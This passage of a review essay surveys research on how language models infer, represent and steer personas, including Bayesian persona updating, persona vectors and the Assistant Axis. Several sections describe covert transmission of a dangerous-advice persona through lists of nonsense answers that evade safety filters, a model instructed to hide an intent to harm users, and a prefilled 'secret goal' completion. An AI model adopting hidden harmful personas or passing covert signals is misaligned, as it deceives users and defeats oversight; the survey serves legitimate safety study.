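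To test the equation, they left out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time, fitted it to the rest and predicted the average behaviour at the strengths left out. For Llama, the correlation between predicted and observed values across the five personas was 0.98 for behaviour and 0.97 for crossover points. For the other two models, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.97 for behaviour, and 0.91 and 0.97 for crossover points. The equation also fitted Llama 3.1 70B, with a correlation of 0.98, but this larger model began to match the personas after only a few examples. This suggests that a more capable model needs fewer examples to adopt a persona. The fit was weaker, at 0.87, for traits the models already tended to show, such as an interest in science.

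These predictions are good but limited. The held-out data differed from the fitted data only in steering strength, and each persona and model had its own four fitted parameters. The equation can therefore fill gaps in existing measurements of a persona's behaviour, but it can't predict a new persona's crossover point, because the theory doesn't determine b or γ.

### Changing the prior or choosing the evidence

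The constant that steering adds to the log odds could in principle be evidence rather than prior. The discount on later examples helps to separate the two. If steering acted like four extra examples, then with γ = 1 and α = 0.5 it would add 2 to the log odds in an empty context (√4), but only 0.3 after 36 examples (√40 − √36). In Bigelow and colleagues' equation, steering adds the same amount at every context length. The equation fits well, so steering does not appear to work like a few more examples.

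The interpretation fails when steering is strong. Increasing the prior should push the answers towards certainty, but in the experiments very strong steering pushed them back towards 50 per cent, even with long contexts full of in-character answers. This is presumably because the activations had moved outside the range the network can use. Steering also worked at only one layer or a few, and it had no clear effect on the behaviour of one small model, phi-4-mini-instruct.

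Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, keep the prior fixed and choose the evidence. They look for prompts that bring out a specified behaviour, so that testers can discover it before a model's release. Their method samples the hidden sources implied by a network's own output and scores each one by how readily it would produce the behaviour. It then searches for a prompt that would shift the posterior towards the high-scoring sources. The samples can be reused for any number of behaviours, and the search itself doesn't require running the network.

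The method treats the posterior as an engineering target, which makes it a practical test of the theory. So far the test covers only very small transformers trained on sequences of zeros and ones, where the true hidden sources are known. The method beat a standard prompt-search technique on some tasks and did much worse on others. Baker and colleagues say that real transformers fit the latent-posterior model "at best loosely". Nobody has a usable list of a chatbot's characters and their probabilities, which the method would need to work on a chatbot.

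### Other ways to get the same curve

An S-shaped curve is weak evidence for gradual inference when it comes from averages. If the model switched to the persona all at once in every sequence, but after 20 examples in one and 50 in another, the average over 100 sequences would still rise smoothly. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their equation fits averages better than raw data, and compare this with findings that people can reason poorly individually but well in aggregate. The difference between averages and individual sequences matters for safety because a predicted crossover at 36 examples wouldn't guarantee that a particular user's conversation with 20 is safe.

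The equation also fits a task that involves no character. Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama sentences from financial news with the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentiment swapped. The equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's held-out behaviour. The model may well have inferred a hidden variable, but that variable was a labelling rule. A similar rule could explain some of the persona results. The in-character answers are half Yes and half No, so the model couldn't do well by copying the most common answer. But for a persona such as psychopathy, it could do well by reversing the answers it would normally give.

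Another limitation is that the equation compares the persona with everything else combined. Suppose the Assistant has a prior of 98.9 per cent, an Assistant playing a villain has 1 per cent, and a sincere villain has 0.1 per cent. A long run of villainous answers rules out the plain Assistant. If the other two characters predict those answers equally well, the odds between them stay at 10 to 1, and the posterior ends at about 91 per cent for the role-player and 9 per cent for the villain. N* would correctly predict when the answers change, but what the model would do once the game was over matters more, and we can't determine that from Yes or No answers to the same list.

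### A character carried by nonsense

If the model has inferred a character rather than just a rule for answering one kind of question, its behaviour should also change in situations the examples never mention. Feng and Radmard (2025) tested an extreme case in *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*. They asked models nonsensical yes-or-no questions, such as whether teaspoons would whistle symphonies if magnets learned origami, and found that the answers could carry information about a persona into a new conversation.

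According to Radmard's longer summary of the work, the researchers first instructed a model to adopt one of two personas, one well behaved and the other prone to dangerous advice in a single area, such as medicine, finance or sport. After the model answered some questions in that area, they asked it the nonsensical questions and recorded the log odds of Yes against No. They chose the questions that best separated the two personas, and gave each one the answer that was relatively more likely under the persona they wanted to transmit. Then they placed this list in a fresh context, without the instruction or the advice, and asked about safety again.

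They measured the effect by comparing the probabilities the model gave to prewritten well-behaved and dangerous replies. The control used the same questions in the same order, but with random answers. In Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, answers from the dangerous persona shifted the probabilities towards dangerous replies. The effect extended from one area of advice to another, so the list conveyed more about character than about topic.

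Small clues can add up in this way if the model treats them as evidence about one source. Suppose each chosen answer has a probability of 60 per cent under one persona and 50 per cent under the other. One answer provides 0.26 bits of evidence for the first persona, but 38 provide 10 bits, enough to raise it from prior odds of about one in a thousand to even odds.

Other results fit less well. In Llama 3.1 8B, questions about finance were insensitive to the lists, and only lists made after medical advice reliably affected every area. In Mistral, leaving out the persona instruction when collecting the answers reversed the effect, so the resulting list made later replies safer even though the dangerous advice was still in the context. Radmard suggests that the model had moved into a "defensive" persona because its own turns contained unexplained bad advice. A Bayesian account can accommodate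 this, since the same advice may be evidence for one character when an instruction explains it and for another when nothing does. However, the account didn't predict the reversal, and if its characters can be chosen freely, it could have explained the opposite result too.

The researchers also selected the questions for their effect on the log odds, so an ordinary conversation would probably convey much less per answer. They measured shifts in probability, not how often the model gave dangerous advice. Even so, the finding is a problem for safety filters, because the evidence depends on associations inside the model that a reader doesn't share, and the list of nonsense would look harmless to that reader.

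### Do models update coherently?

The Bayesian theory also predicts the size of each update. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested this on base models with up to 14 billion parameters, using text much like a character's self-description. In one example, a speaker is about to name a favourite author, either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The researchers measured how probable each name was before and after the speaker mentioned a preference for social observers. They also measured how probable that remark was once the speaker had named each author. Under Bayes' rule, the probabilities of the remark determine how much it should shift the probabilities of the names.

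The models updated in the right direction 64 to 76 per cent of the time, but not far enough. The slope of actual against expected updates was between 0.30 and 0.48, and perfect updating would give 1. At a slope of 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by 100 multiplies them by only 9. Larger models were generally more coherent. Imran and colleagues couldn't explain the shortfall, though they suspect it has to do with how improbable their evidence sentences were compared with the names.

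Bigelow and colleagues' discount, by contrast, may not be a mistake. Suppose a coin either always lands heads or has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. The first head gives 1 bit of evidence for the all-heads coin. The second gives only 0.58 bits, because the first has already made biases towards heads more probable, and the tenth gives 0.14. A perfect reasoner would apply this discount. "Everything except the persona" similarly covers many characters, and as examples accumulate, the ones that remain plausible are those most like the persona. Exact inference over many characters could therefore produce a value of α above 0, because the two-way equation treats all the characters other than the persona as a single alternative.

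Models can also update too much. In *BayesBench* (2026), models saw 100 flips of a biased coin and estimated the chance of heads as they went. Their estimates usually moved the right way, but smaller models stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones often became overconfident and moved too far towards 0 or 1. In similar experiments, *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) attributed most of the errors to badly calibrated priors and found the updating broadly sound. It also found that the flips in the context outweighed an explicit statement of the coin's bias. If the same holds for characters, a long record of contradictory behaviour could outweigh a description of the Assistant at the top of a conversation.

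Models infer much more accurately when they reason before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models invented protein-classification problems with all the relevant probabilities stated. Without reasoning, even recent models gave the right answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal reasoner did. With reasoning, they calculated the posterior almost exactly. When the problem had no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the results of simulations it hadn't run, but it came close to the ideal once it could execute code. These models were asked to calculate, whereas a chatbot doesn't usually work out the odds of its possible characters before it greets a user, so the inference behind a persona is probably closer to the condition without reasoning.

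The strongest claim against the theory comes from *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024), which tests whether a model's own output changes its probabilities on average. Suppose a model gives one character a probability of 70 per cent and another 30 per cent, and then keeps writing. Each continuation may settle on one character, but if the model is Bayesian, about 70 per cent of continuations should settle on the first. Text the model generated contains no new information, so its probabilities must stay the same on average, which is called the martingale property. In experiments with simple artificial data, Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this property in some settings. The averages held steady over short continuations and drifted over longer ones.

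Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept the violations and measure their effect on prediction in bits. Transformers' predictions depend on the order of a set of coin flips, which an exact Bayesian would ignore. Yet after 256 flips, encoding with the predictions of Qwen 2.5 7B took only 0.020 bits more per flip than with the ideal ones, and with those of the 14-billion-parameter version, 0.011 bits more. Chlon and colleagues also tested a simpler explanation, that the models predict each symbol at the frequency seen so far. The models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones, especially when there were few examples. With many examples the two methods give the same predictions, so long contexts can't distinguish them.

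An error of 0.02 bits hardly matters for predicting coins, but knowing who is speaking may itself improve prediction by only about 0.05 bits per token, and an error of similar size in ordinary text could obscure that gain. Order also matters in conversation. A speaker who turns hostile after an insult is a different character from one who was hostile before it, so a good predictor of dialogue should take the sequence into account.

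*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues more modestly that a Bayesian model can be useful even when the system only roughly approximates Bayesian inference, partly because the departures from it are informative. For characters, the most relevant departure is the drift that Falck and colleagues found, since much of a conversation consists of the model's own words. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, looked for this drift by having Llama 3.1 8B answer ordinary multiple-choice questions, each many times in a row, with its earlier answers left in the context. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

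Placing five independently drawn answers in the context beforehand removed most of the shift. Kim and colleagues suggest that the accumulated answers act as a short summary of the model's uncertainty, which later predictions follow. They add that a steady average is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian coherence. If characters behave the same way, a model's first few replies could move it towards a persona without new evidence from the user, and its later replies would keep it there.

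## How characters are represented inside the model

A model's activations might show whether it has estimated who is speaking or has only picked up a rule for answering, which we can't tell from its answers alone. If a network compresses the context into an estimate of the speaker, that estimate should occupy few dimensions, because a character is a short summary. It should shift in step with the posterior as evidence accumulates. Changing it should also change what the model writes, since an estimate with no effect on the output would save no bits. None of this is certain in advance, because a transformer can look up a speaker's earlier remarks without summarising them.

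### Small networks with a known right answer

The posterior is easiest to look for in small networks trained on artificial data, where researchers can calculate it exactly. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on the output of simple random machines. In their introductory example, a machine emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Someone who starts watching at an unknown point has to infer which step comes next. After "01", it must be the random digit, while after "10", the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely. The next digit has a one in two chance of being 0 after either pair. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 if the pair was "01", and has only a one in four chance of being 0 if the pair was "10".

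The watcher's belief is a list of three probabilities, one for each step, which Bayes' rule updates after every digit. The list is called a belief state because it is enough to predict the whole future sequence. For another machine with three hidden states, an ideal watcher's beliefs form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear readout from the network's 64 residual-stream activations to these beliefs, and its outputs formed the same fractal. A readout fitted to a fifth of the data also worked on the other four fifths. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the readout placed every point at the centre of the triangle, so the fitting procedure hadn't created the fractal.

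They also tested whether a network keeps distinctions that it doesn't need for predicting the next token. Here the machine emitted two random digits and then a third that showed whether the two differed. Many of its 36 belief states imply the same probabilities for the next digit. Yet distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and poorly matched distances between the next-digit predictions (0.31). The close match appeared only when the readout used all the layers together. Similarly, an Assistant playing a villain and a sincere villain could give the same next answer but behave differently later. The experiment suggests that a network can represent the two differently even while their answers match, provided its training text contained such differences.

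The hidden state of these machines changes at every step, whereas a speaker usually stays the same throughout a text. Yan and colleagues studied networks whose training sequences each had one fixed source. In one experiment, the source was a biased die, chosen at the start and rolled throughout, and a six-layer transformer saw only the rolls. For each source k, they defined a task vector θₖ, which is the average activation after a long sequence from k, minus the average over all sources. They proposed that the activations at position t are approximately

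hₜ ≈ μₜ + Σ βₜ,ₖ θₖ + ν(sₜ)

Here μₜ is the average activation at that position, and ν(sₜ) encodes the current token. The weights βₜ,ₖ are never negative and sum to one. With three sources, the task vectors are the corners of a triangle, and the weights locate the network's state inside it. If the network is doing Bayesian inference, βₜ,ₖ should equal the posterior probability of source k given the tokens so far.

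The weights tracked the exact posterior for dice, Markov chains (sequences in which each token depends on the one before), and a regression problem. To test whether the weights affect the output, Yan and colleagues replaced them with random ones and calculated what a predictor with those beliefs should predict. They measured the remaining error as a KL divergence, which is the extra code length per token from using the wrong probabilities. For Markov chains, the intervention reduced the error from 0.23 to 0.06. When they swapped two of the task vectors, which leaves the plane of the triangle unchanged, the error was 0.14, so each corner has to be matched with its own source. When they steered to the most likely source alone, the error was 0.09, which is evidence that the network blends the sources instead of choosing one.

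In these small networks, then, the summary is compact, follows the evidence and controls the output. But Yan and colleagues also found that networks can predict without matching the sequence to a die learned in training. They trained networks on three common dice, which supplied 90 per cent of the sequences, and up to 1,024 rare ones. Given a sequence from a new die, such a network relied on a running record of the outcomes so far, stored in directions nearly at right angles to the task vectors. Suppressing the task vectors' directions removed all the benefit of context for the common dice, but only about an eighth of it for new dice. Suppressing the directions that store the running record removed 96 per cent of the benefit for new dice and 4 per cent for the common ones.

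A language model might similarly continue an unfamiliar speaker's text by tracking that speaker's habits, without treating the speaker as any known character. The amount of training data per source affected which method the networks used. When each rare source kept a fixed share of the data, the networks still recognised individual sources at every number of sources tested, up to 256. If this carries over to language, a model is more likely to store Sherlock Holmes than a narrator from one obscure novel. The two methods also overlap somewhat, because the activations for a new source partly encoded which common sources it resembled.

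### A language with no short summary

The same study includes a case that does not fit this pattern. Each sequence contained a string of 20 balanced brackets, scattered among random digits. The hidden source was the particular string, one of 16,796 possibilities. The network learned to predict the sequences almost as well as possible.

The complete history of brackets explained about 97 per cent of the variation in the activations. The number of brackets still open, an obvious compact summary, explained only 16 to 42 per cent, depending on the layer. A small classifier could identify which of the 35 possible histories of seven brackets had occurred from two numbers computed from the activations, with 98.6 per cent accuracy. The network had kept the whole history, presumably because two histories with the same number of open brackets can belong to different strings and continue differently.

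Dependence on earlier tokens isn't enough to cause this. The weighted-mixture picture still held when each token depended on up to ten previous tokens, as long as the researchers accounted for them. It failed when no limited stretch of recent text captured everything the next token depended on.

Conversation probably includes both kinds of structure. A speaker's sarcasm is like the bias of a die, because almost any sample of remarks will reveal it. What the speaker has promised, conceded or concealed is more like the brackets, because it depends on the exact sequence of events. A compact persona could therefore summarise temperament well but contain very little information about the state of a negotiation.

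### Three personas in a chat model

Yan and colleagues then looked for the triangle in Llama 3.1 8B. They listed up to 128 first-person statements by one of the personas that Bigelow and colleagues had used, ended the list with "Another statement about myself:", and recorded the activations at that point. The three personas were psychopathy, agreeableness and interest in science. For lists of psychopathic statements, the weight on psychopathy rose as follows:

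| Statements in the context | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on psychopathy | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

Averaged over the three personas, the final weight on the right one was 0.96, and Qwen 2.5 7B gave nearly the same figure.

The researchers built each task vector from other lists of 128 statements by the same persona, so a weight near 1 mainly shows that different samples of a persona's statements produce similar representations. It doesn't show that the model was 96 per cent sure who was speaking. The researchers also chose the three personas furthest apart among the five they measured. Nobody can calculate a chat model's true posterior, so we can't check here for the match with the posterior seen in the small networks.

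A further experiment casts some doubt on whether the weights are probabilities. Yan and colleagues mixed psychopathic and scientific statements in lists of 32, and the weight on psychopathy rose almost in a straight line with the proportion of psychopathic statements. They regard this as evidence of graded belief. But if the speaker must be one persona or the other, and each statement supplies one bit of evidence for the persona it came from, a list with 24 psychopathic statements and 8 scientific ones gives a net 16 bits, or odds of about 65,000 to 1 that the speaker is the psychopath. A posterior would therefore jump from one persona to the other near the midpoint, whereas a running average of the statements would rise steadily, as the weight did.

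A speaker can be both a psychopath and interested in science. A weight of 0.5 on psychopathy could mean an even chance that the speaker is a psychopath, or near certainty that the speaker is partly one. The same activations would fit both readings, but the difference matters greatly for safety, because only the first leaves open the possibility that the speaker is harmless.

The weights correlate with behaviour. When the context consisted of yes-or-no questions, as in Bigelow and colleagues' experiment, the weight on the persona correlated with the log odds of an in-character answer at 0.92 in Llama and 0.97 in Qwen. Yan and colleagues did not test whether changing these weights would change the answers in either model. The causal evidence for large models comes from vectors that researchers construct in another way.

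### Extracting a persona vector

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues published the usual recipe in 2025 under the title *Persona Vectors*. A language model first writes pairs of instructions, one asking for a trait such as politeness and the other for its opposite, along with questions likely to bring the trait out. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and a judge model scores how strongly each answer shows the trait. The researchers keep the answers that differ clearly, average the activations over the tokens of each answer, and subtract:

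v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

Both sides use the same questions, so most of what the activations encode about the questions' subject matter should cancel. Researchers can then steer the model by adding a multiple of v to its activations. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) report in *The Assistant Axis* that the original work used such vectors to monitor and steer traits including sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) extends the method to 53 traits at five steering strengths, and steers with two traits at once.

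Some traits respond to steering less than others. *PERSONA* (2026) steered a model while it answered questions that had not been used to build the steering vectors. Adding dependability made little difference because the model already scored near the maximum, and self-interest was hard to bring out even with strong steering. *PERSONA* attributes this resistance to safety training. The same pattern would also follow from Bigelow and colleagues' equation, in which steering adds a constant to the log odds. Adding 2 to the natural log odds raises a probability of 50 per cent to 88 per cent, but raises one of 0.25 per cent only to 1.8 per cent. A very low prior can therefore make a trait resist steering, even without a separate mechanism that blocks it.

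Vectors for different traits also overlap. In *PERSONA*, the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" point in partly the same direction, probably because anxious people in the training text are often also inattentive. We should expect this overlap if a persona is a bundle of correlated traits, but also if the vectors record which words tend to appear together, so it isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

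Anthropic's Claude Haiku provides better evidence of a character, because a single feature (a pattern in the activations that researchers can associate with a concept) affects several kinds of behaviour. Asked its age, Haiku normally explains that it is an AI. When researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread amplified one feature linked to preschool children, it answered, "I'm 5 years old!" Features of this kind, together with another feature that indicates difficulty, also influence whether the model says it doesn't know the answer to a problem. The difficulty feature was also active when the instructions described a graduate student, but it didn't make the model refuse in that role. Age and mathematical ability go together in children, and in Haiku they seem to depend on a shared representation.

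Successful steering shows that a direction can change behaviour, but not that the model ordinarily uses that direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the data don't determine a unique vector. For instance, if some component of the activations has no effect on later layers, adding any amount of it to a steering vector produces another vector that works equally well. The examples used to build a vector can also differ in more than the intended trait. One of the paper's pairs for formality contrasts a professional email about quarterly performance with a text message to a friend about the same quarter. The difference between their activations will include formality and whatever else distinguishes emails from text messages.

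### The Assistant among 275 roles

Lu and colleagues applied a similar procedure to whole characters. With Claude Sonnet 4's help, they listed 275 roles, including engineer, teenager, ghost and swarm. For each role, they combined five instructions with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers. A judge model separated the answers in which the tested model fully took on the role from those in which it showed some of the role's traits but still identified itself as an AI. The researchers then averaged the activations within each group for each role, which gave between 377 and 463 vectors per model for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

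They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most, and so on. It took 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama to account for 70 per cent of the variance between roles. In a similar analysis of 240 traits, it took only 4, 4 and 7.

These are small numbers for activations with thousands of dimensions, but they don't tell us how many bits the components hold, because a single dimension can hold a number to any precision. If each component distinguished four levels, it would hold 2 bits, so eight components would hold 16 bits and nineteen would hold 38. That is in the range of the short descriptions considered earlier, where naming one of 1,024 characters took 10 bits. Lu and colleagues did not measure how finely the models use each component, so the true figure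 could be higher or lower.

The components also explained only 19.4 to 33.6 per cent of the variance in activations, depending on the model, across 18,777 Assistant replies from a collection of ordinary chats. Lu and colleagues suppose that most of the rest concerns the content and grammar of the reply. This fits the modest version of the compression claim, in which a small summary of the character accompanies much other information. Even the variance that the components explain may partly reflect subject matter. A model playing a chef will tend to mention kitchens when it answers a general question, and this will affect the average activation for "chef".

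The first component was much the same in all three models, with roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant at one end and bard, ghost and leviathan at the other. The roles' positions along it had a correlation above 0.92 between models. Later components were less similar. In Qwen and Llama, the second ran from collective beings such as swarms and hives to individuals such as teenagers, but in Gemma it ran from informal to systematic roles.

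When the models answered without playing a role, their average activations lay almost at the evaluator end of the first component, only 3 per cent of its range from the edge. On the other nine leading components, they lay well towards the middle. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis directly, as

Assistant Axis = average activation of the default Assistant − average of the fully played roles

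The vector's cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at each model's middle layer, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

The choice of roles could explain part of this geometry. The components found by principal component analysis depend on how the supplied items differ, so a list of half ghosts and half accountants would produce a first component running from ghosts to accountants in almost any model that could tell them apart. All three models received the same list, which makes agreement between them less surprising. The analysis also combined fully played roles with answers that still identified the speaker as an AI, so its data already contained a contrast between Assistant and non-Assistant. Weighting the characters by how often they occur in the training text would give a fairer estimate of dimension. The analysis could at least be repeated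 with whole families of roles left out, to see whether the same components still appear.

The steering experiments don't depend on the list in the same way. Lu and colleagues took 50 roles close to the Assistant, which the models would normally play while still describing themselves as AIs. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen said it was Qwen. Steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. All three models became more likely to drop the Assistant's identity, although Gemma took on nonhuman identities more often than human ones. Very strong steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the Assistant made the models less likely to adopt harmful personas when prompted to. It reduced the proportion of harmful answers, usually by redirecting the reply to something harmless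 rather than producing a refusal.

The axis therefore causally affects which character the model plays. Lu and colleagues also used it to track drift during conversations. But it measures distance from the Assistant better than it identifies the new character. An angel and a demon lie about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon is more likely to help with a harmful request.

### Before the Assistant existed

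If post-training selects a character that the network had already learned, as in the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, the directions that separate characters should be present in the base model. Lu and colleagues tested this by giving the base version of Gemma 2 27B the answers that the post-trained version had written and repeating their analysis on the base model's activations. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with their counterparts in the post-trained model. The default Assistant's answers again fell at one end of the first component.

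The base model processed text in these characters' voices but did not generate it. The match therefore shows that the base model could already distinguish consultants from ghosts along nearly the same directions, but not that it contained a ready-made Assistant persona. The comparison also covers only one model.

A second experiment comes closer to testing what the axis represented before post-training. Lu and colleagues extracted the axis from post-trained models and used it to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. The models completed each opening, such as "My job is to", 400 times at each steering strength. Steering towards the Assistant produced more speakers who were therapists or consultants and fewer with a religious purpose. After "I would describe myself as", it produced more speakers who called themselves friendly or helpful.

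In its summary of the work, Anthropic suggests that the Assistant may inherit properties from these human characters. The experiment more directly supports a weaker claim, that the direction that later marks the Assistant was already associated with helpful professionals before post-training. It doesn't show how much of the Assistant came with that direction and how much post-training added, including the knowledge that it is an AI.

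### Recognising one's own writing

If the Assistant is the character a model starts from, it may also be the standard by which the model judges other characters. Asvin G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, tested this by asking Llama 3.1 70B whether it had written a given text. The model first wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare. It then judged the summaries as each persona and as the plain Assistant. The result was a table of how readily each character claimed each character's writing as its own.

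The Assistant was very willing to claim the librarian's summaries (an average probability of 0.89) and hardly ever the pirate's (0.05). Three measurements explain much of this pattern:

- The further a persona's activations were from the Assistant's, the less often the Assistant claimed its writing (a correlation of −0.88).
- The Assistant also made fewer claims when it was much more uncertain than the writer's own persona about the next tokens of the text (−0.81).
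- Personas further from the Assistant in activations also wrote text for which this gap in uncertainty was larger (0.66).

G. also found a closer link with compression by comparing the probability of each persona's text under that persona's instruction with its probability under the Assistant. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is the number of extra bits needed to encode the text with the Assistant's predictions instead of the persona's. This number had a correlation of 0.73 with the distance between the persona's activations and the Assistant's, so the two measures are related but not equivalent.

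G. also observed this extra surprisal fall as the model read. Llama was told to answer a question about looking at the stars in three roles: a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. It then reread each answer under the instruction to be a helpful assistant. Over the first 20 tokens, average surprisal was two to three times as high as under the original instruction. By 80 tokens the ratio was much smaller, as expected of a mixture of characters.

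The results were less consistent when a character other than the Assistant was judging. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with an average probability of 0.97, but the dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30. For personas near the Assistant, such as the professor, the persona's own uncertainty minus the writer's predicted its claims, as we would expect if each character compared itself with the actual writer. This difference did not predict the claims of the most distinctive personas. A better predictor was how much less uncertain they were about the text than the Assistant was, regardless of who had written it.

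G. tried each of the 22 personas in the Assistant's place to see whether any other character could serve as the reference. The Assistant ranked in the top three of the 23 candidates for seven of the eight most distinctive judges. It wasn't always the best, but no other candidate worked as consistently. It worked badly for judges similar to itself, and the base model didn't work well for them either.

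G. suggests that the model, when playing the pirate, carries out an approximate likelihood-ratio test to compare whether the pirate or the Assistant is the more likely author. The Assistant would be available for comparison because every persona is a displacement from it. The correlations are consistent with this explanation, but it depends on a choice of coordinates. Researchers compute a persona vector by subtracting the Assistant's activations from the persona's, but they could equally well subtract the librarian's, so their calculation doesn't show that the network uses the Assistant as its origin.

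A simpler explanation is that the Assistant's uncertainty may just measure how colourful a text is, and a pirate may be inclined to claim anything colourful. The table partly fits this, because the distinctive characters often claimed each other's writing. Intervening on the representation of the Assistant while the pirate is judging would separate the two explanations, but G. didn't do this. The paper's steering experiment instead changes a direction associated with uncertainty in general. Pushing this direction one way made the model claim almost every summary, including those written by people, and pushing it the other way made it disown almost all of them. Uncertainty therefore causally affects self-recognition, but the evidence that the Assistant is the reference remains correlational.

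### What a search for directions can miss

All these methods find linear structure more easily than nonlinear structure. Lu and colleagues think that their linear axis is probably too simple a picture of the Assistant, and that some of its character is probably in the weights and never appears as a distinct pattern of activations. Averaged over many conversations, the activations of the car dealer who lies only when the buyer can't check might resemble those of an honest salesman who occasionally lapses. The average would blur the rule that connects the lie to the buyer's ignorance, because that rule would be in how the network responds to each buyer.

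The search may also favour features that post-training reused over features that it created. Researchers can look for a pirate feature by asking the model to play a pirate, because pre-training supplied the word and many examples. The same is true of sycophancy, calm and any other listed role or trait. But a tendency that appeared only during reinforcement learning, and that no human character has, might have no name that researchers could use in a prompt. Even if it strongly affected behaviour, it would not be on the list of 275 roles, and it might be part of the 66 to 81 per cent of variance that the persona components left unexplained. Finding that the Assistant draws on familiar characters is therefore good evidence that post-training reuses them, but weak evidence that it adds nothing else.

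Researchers could reduce this bias by starting without any roles. They could run a base model and its post-trained version on the same text, find the directions in which the two models' activations differ most, and only then check which of those directions match known characters. If nearly all of them did, the case that the Assistant is mostly a reused character would be much stronger. Any of these directions that matched no character would be worth steering along to see what it does.

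## How post-training selects a character

The base version of Gemma 2 27B separates consultant characters from ghost characters along nearly the same direction that marks the Assistant after post-training. The persona selection model (Marks and colleagues, February 2026) may explain why.

On this account, pre-training teaches a network a distribution over characters, including many hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training provides evidence about which hypotheses are right. Training the network to answer request x with reply y raises the probability of hypotheses under which the Assistant would say y and lowers the probability of the rest. This narrows the distribution, though the context of each conversation can still shift it. We should then predict what a chatbot will do by asking what the Assistant, as the network models it, would do.

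On this account, the Assistant can still acquire skills that no earlier character had, such as the syntax for calling a developer's software tools, and the network can portray the Assistant badly or stop portraying it. Marks and colleagues also leave open whether goals could arise outside any character. But they hold that post-training refines the Assistant without changing its basic nature. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the view, places these refinements "roughly within the space of existing personas".

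### Why training would reuse a character

The argument depends on the base model already containing the characters, and this is its best-supported premise. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors form early in pre-training, and that vectors taken from base checkpoints (copies of the network saved during pre-training) still steer the finished chat model. Post-training mostly changed how strongly each trait showed.

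*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) tests whether a base model can recognise a character that a post-trained model is playing. Amram told Olmo 3 7B Instruct that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity, so it should act helpful, harmless and honest. The model then answered everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change, and filters removed suspicious answers. Amram measured the probability the base model assigned to each answer when given a description of an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user, and again when given a description of a plain assistant. The difference between the two log probabilities is the evidence term in Bayes' rule.

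When this evidence was summed over 30 answers, the secretly harmful source scored higher than the ordinary one 94 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The chat model that wrote the answers scored 36 per cent when Amram asked it directly, and GPT-4.1 scored 48. So the base model associates some feature of the wording with a harmful character, even where a chat model can't identify that feature. But an instruction created this character, so the test shows only that the base model and the chat model that wrote the answers share associations. It doesn't show that training selects among them.

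A more anecdotal hint comes from Claude Opus 4. When Marks and colleagues started its private reasoning with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips". That goal is a stock example in stories about rogue AI, and post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded it.

The argument also depends on the trained behaviour being something a character from the training text could plausibly do. This is mostly true of a chatbot, because a knowledgeable and decent person could have written nearly all of its training replies. Marks and colleagues suggest that it might not be true of a system that interprets industrial sensors or operates machinery in hundreds of factories at once.

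Finally, reusing a mechanism has to be simpler than building a new one. A network that can write believable characters already has general machinery for pursuing goals, so post-training only needs to specify the Assistant's goals and beliefs. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which adapted one set of forelimb bones to many purposes instead of growing a second set. In terms of code length, naming a known character takes only a few bits, fewer than describing a new agent in full.

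This last premise is plausible but has little direct support. Networks with no pre-training have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a character. Evidence on how much post-training adds is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn ciphers that are rare in pre-training text, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. They expect this part of the case to weaken as developers do more post-training.

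### The stronger claim that fine-tuning is conditioning

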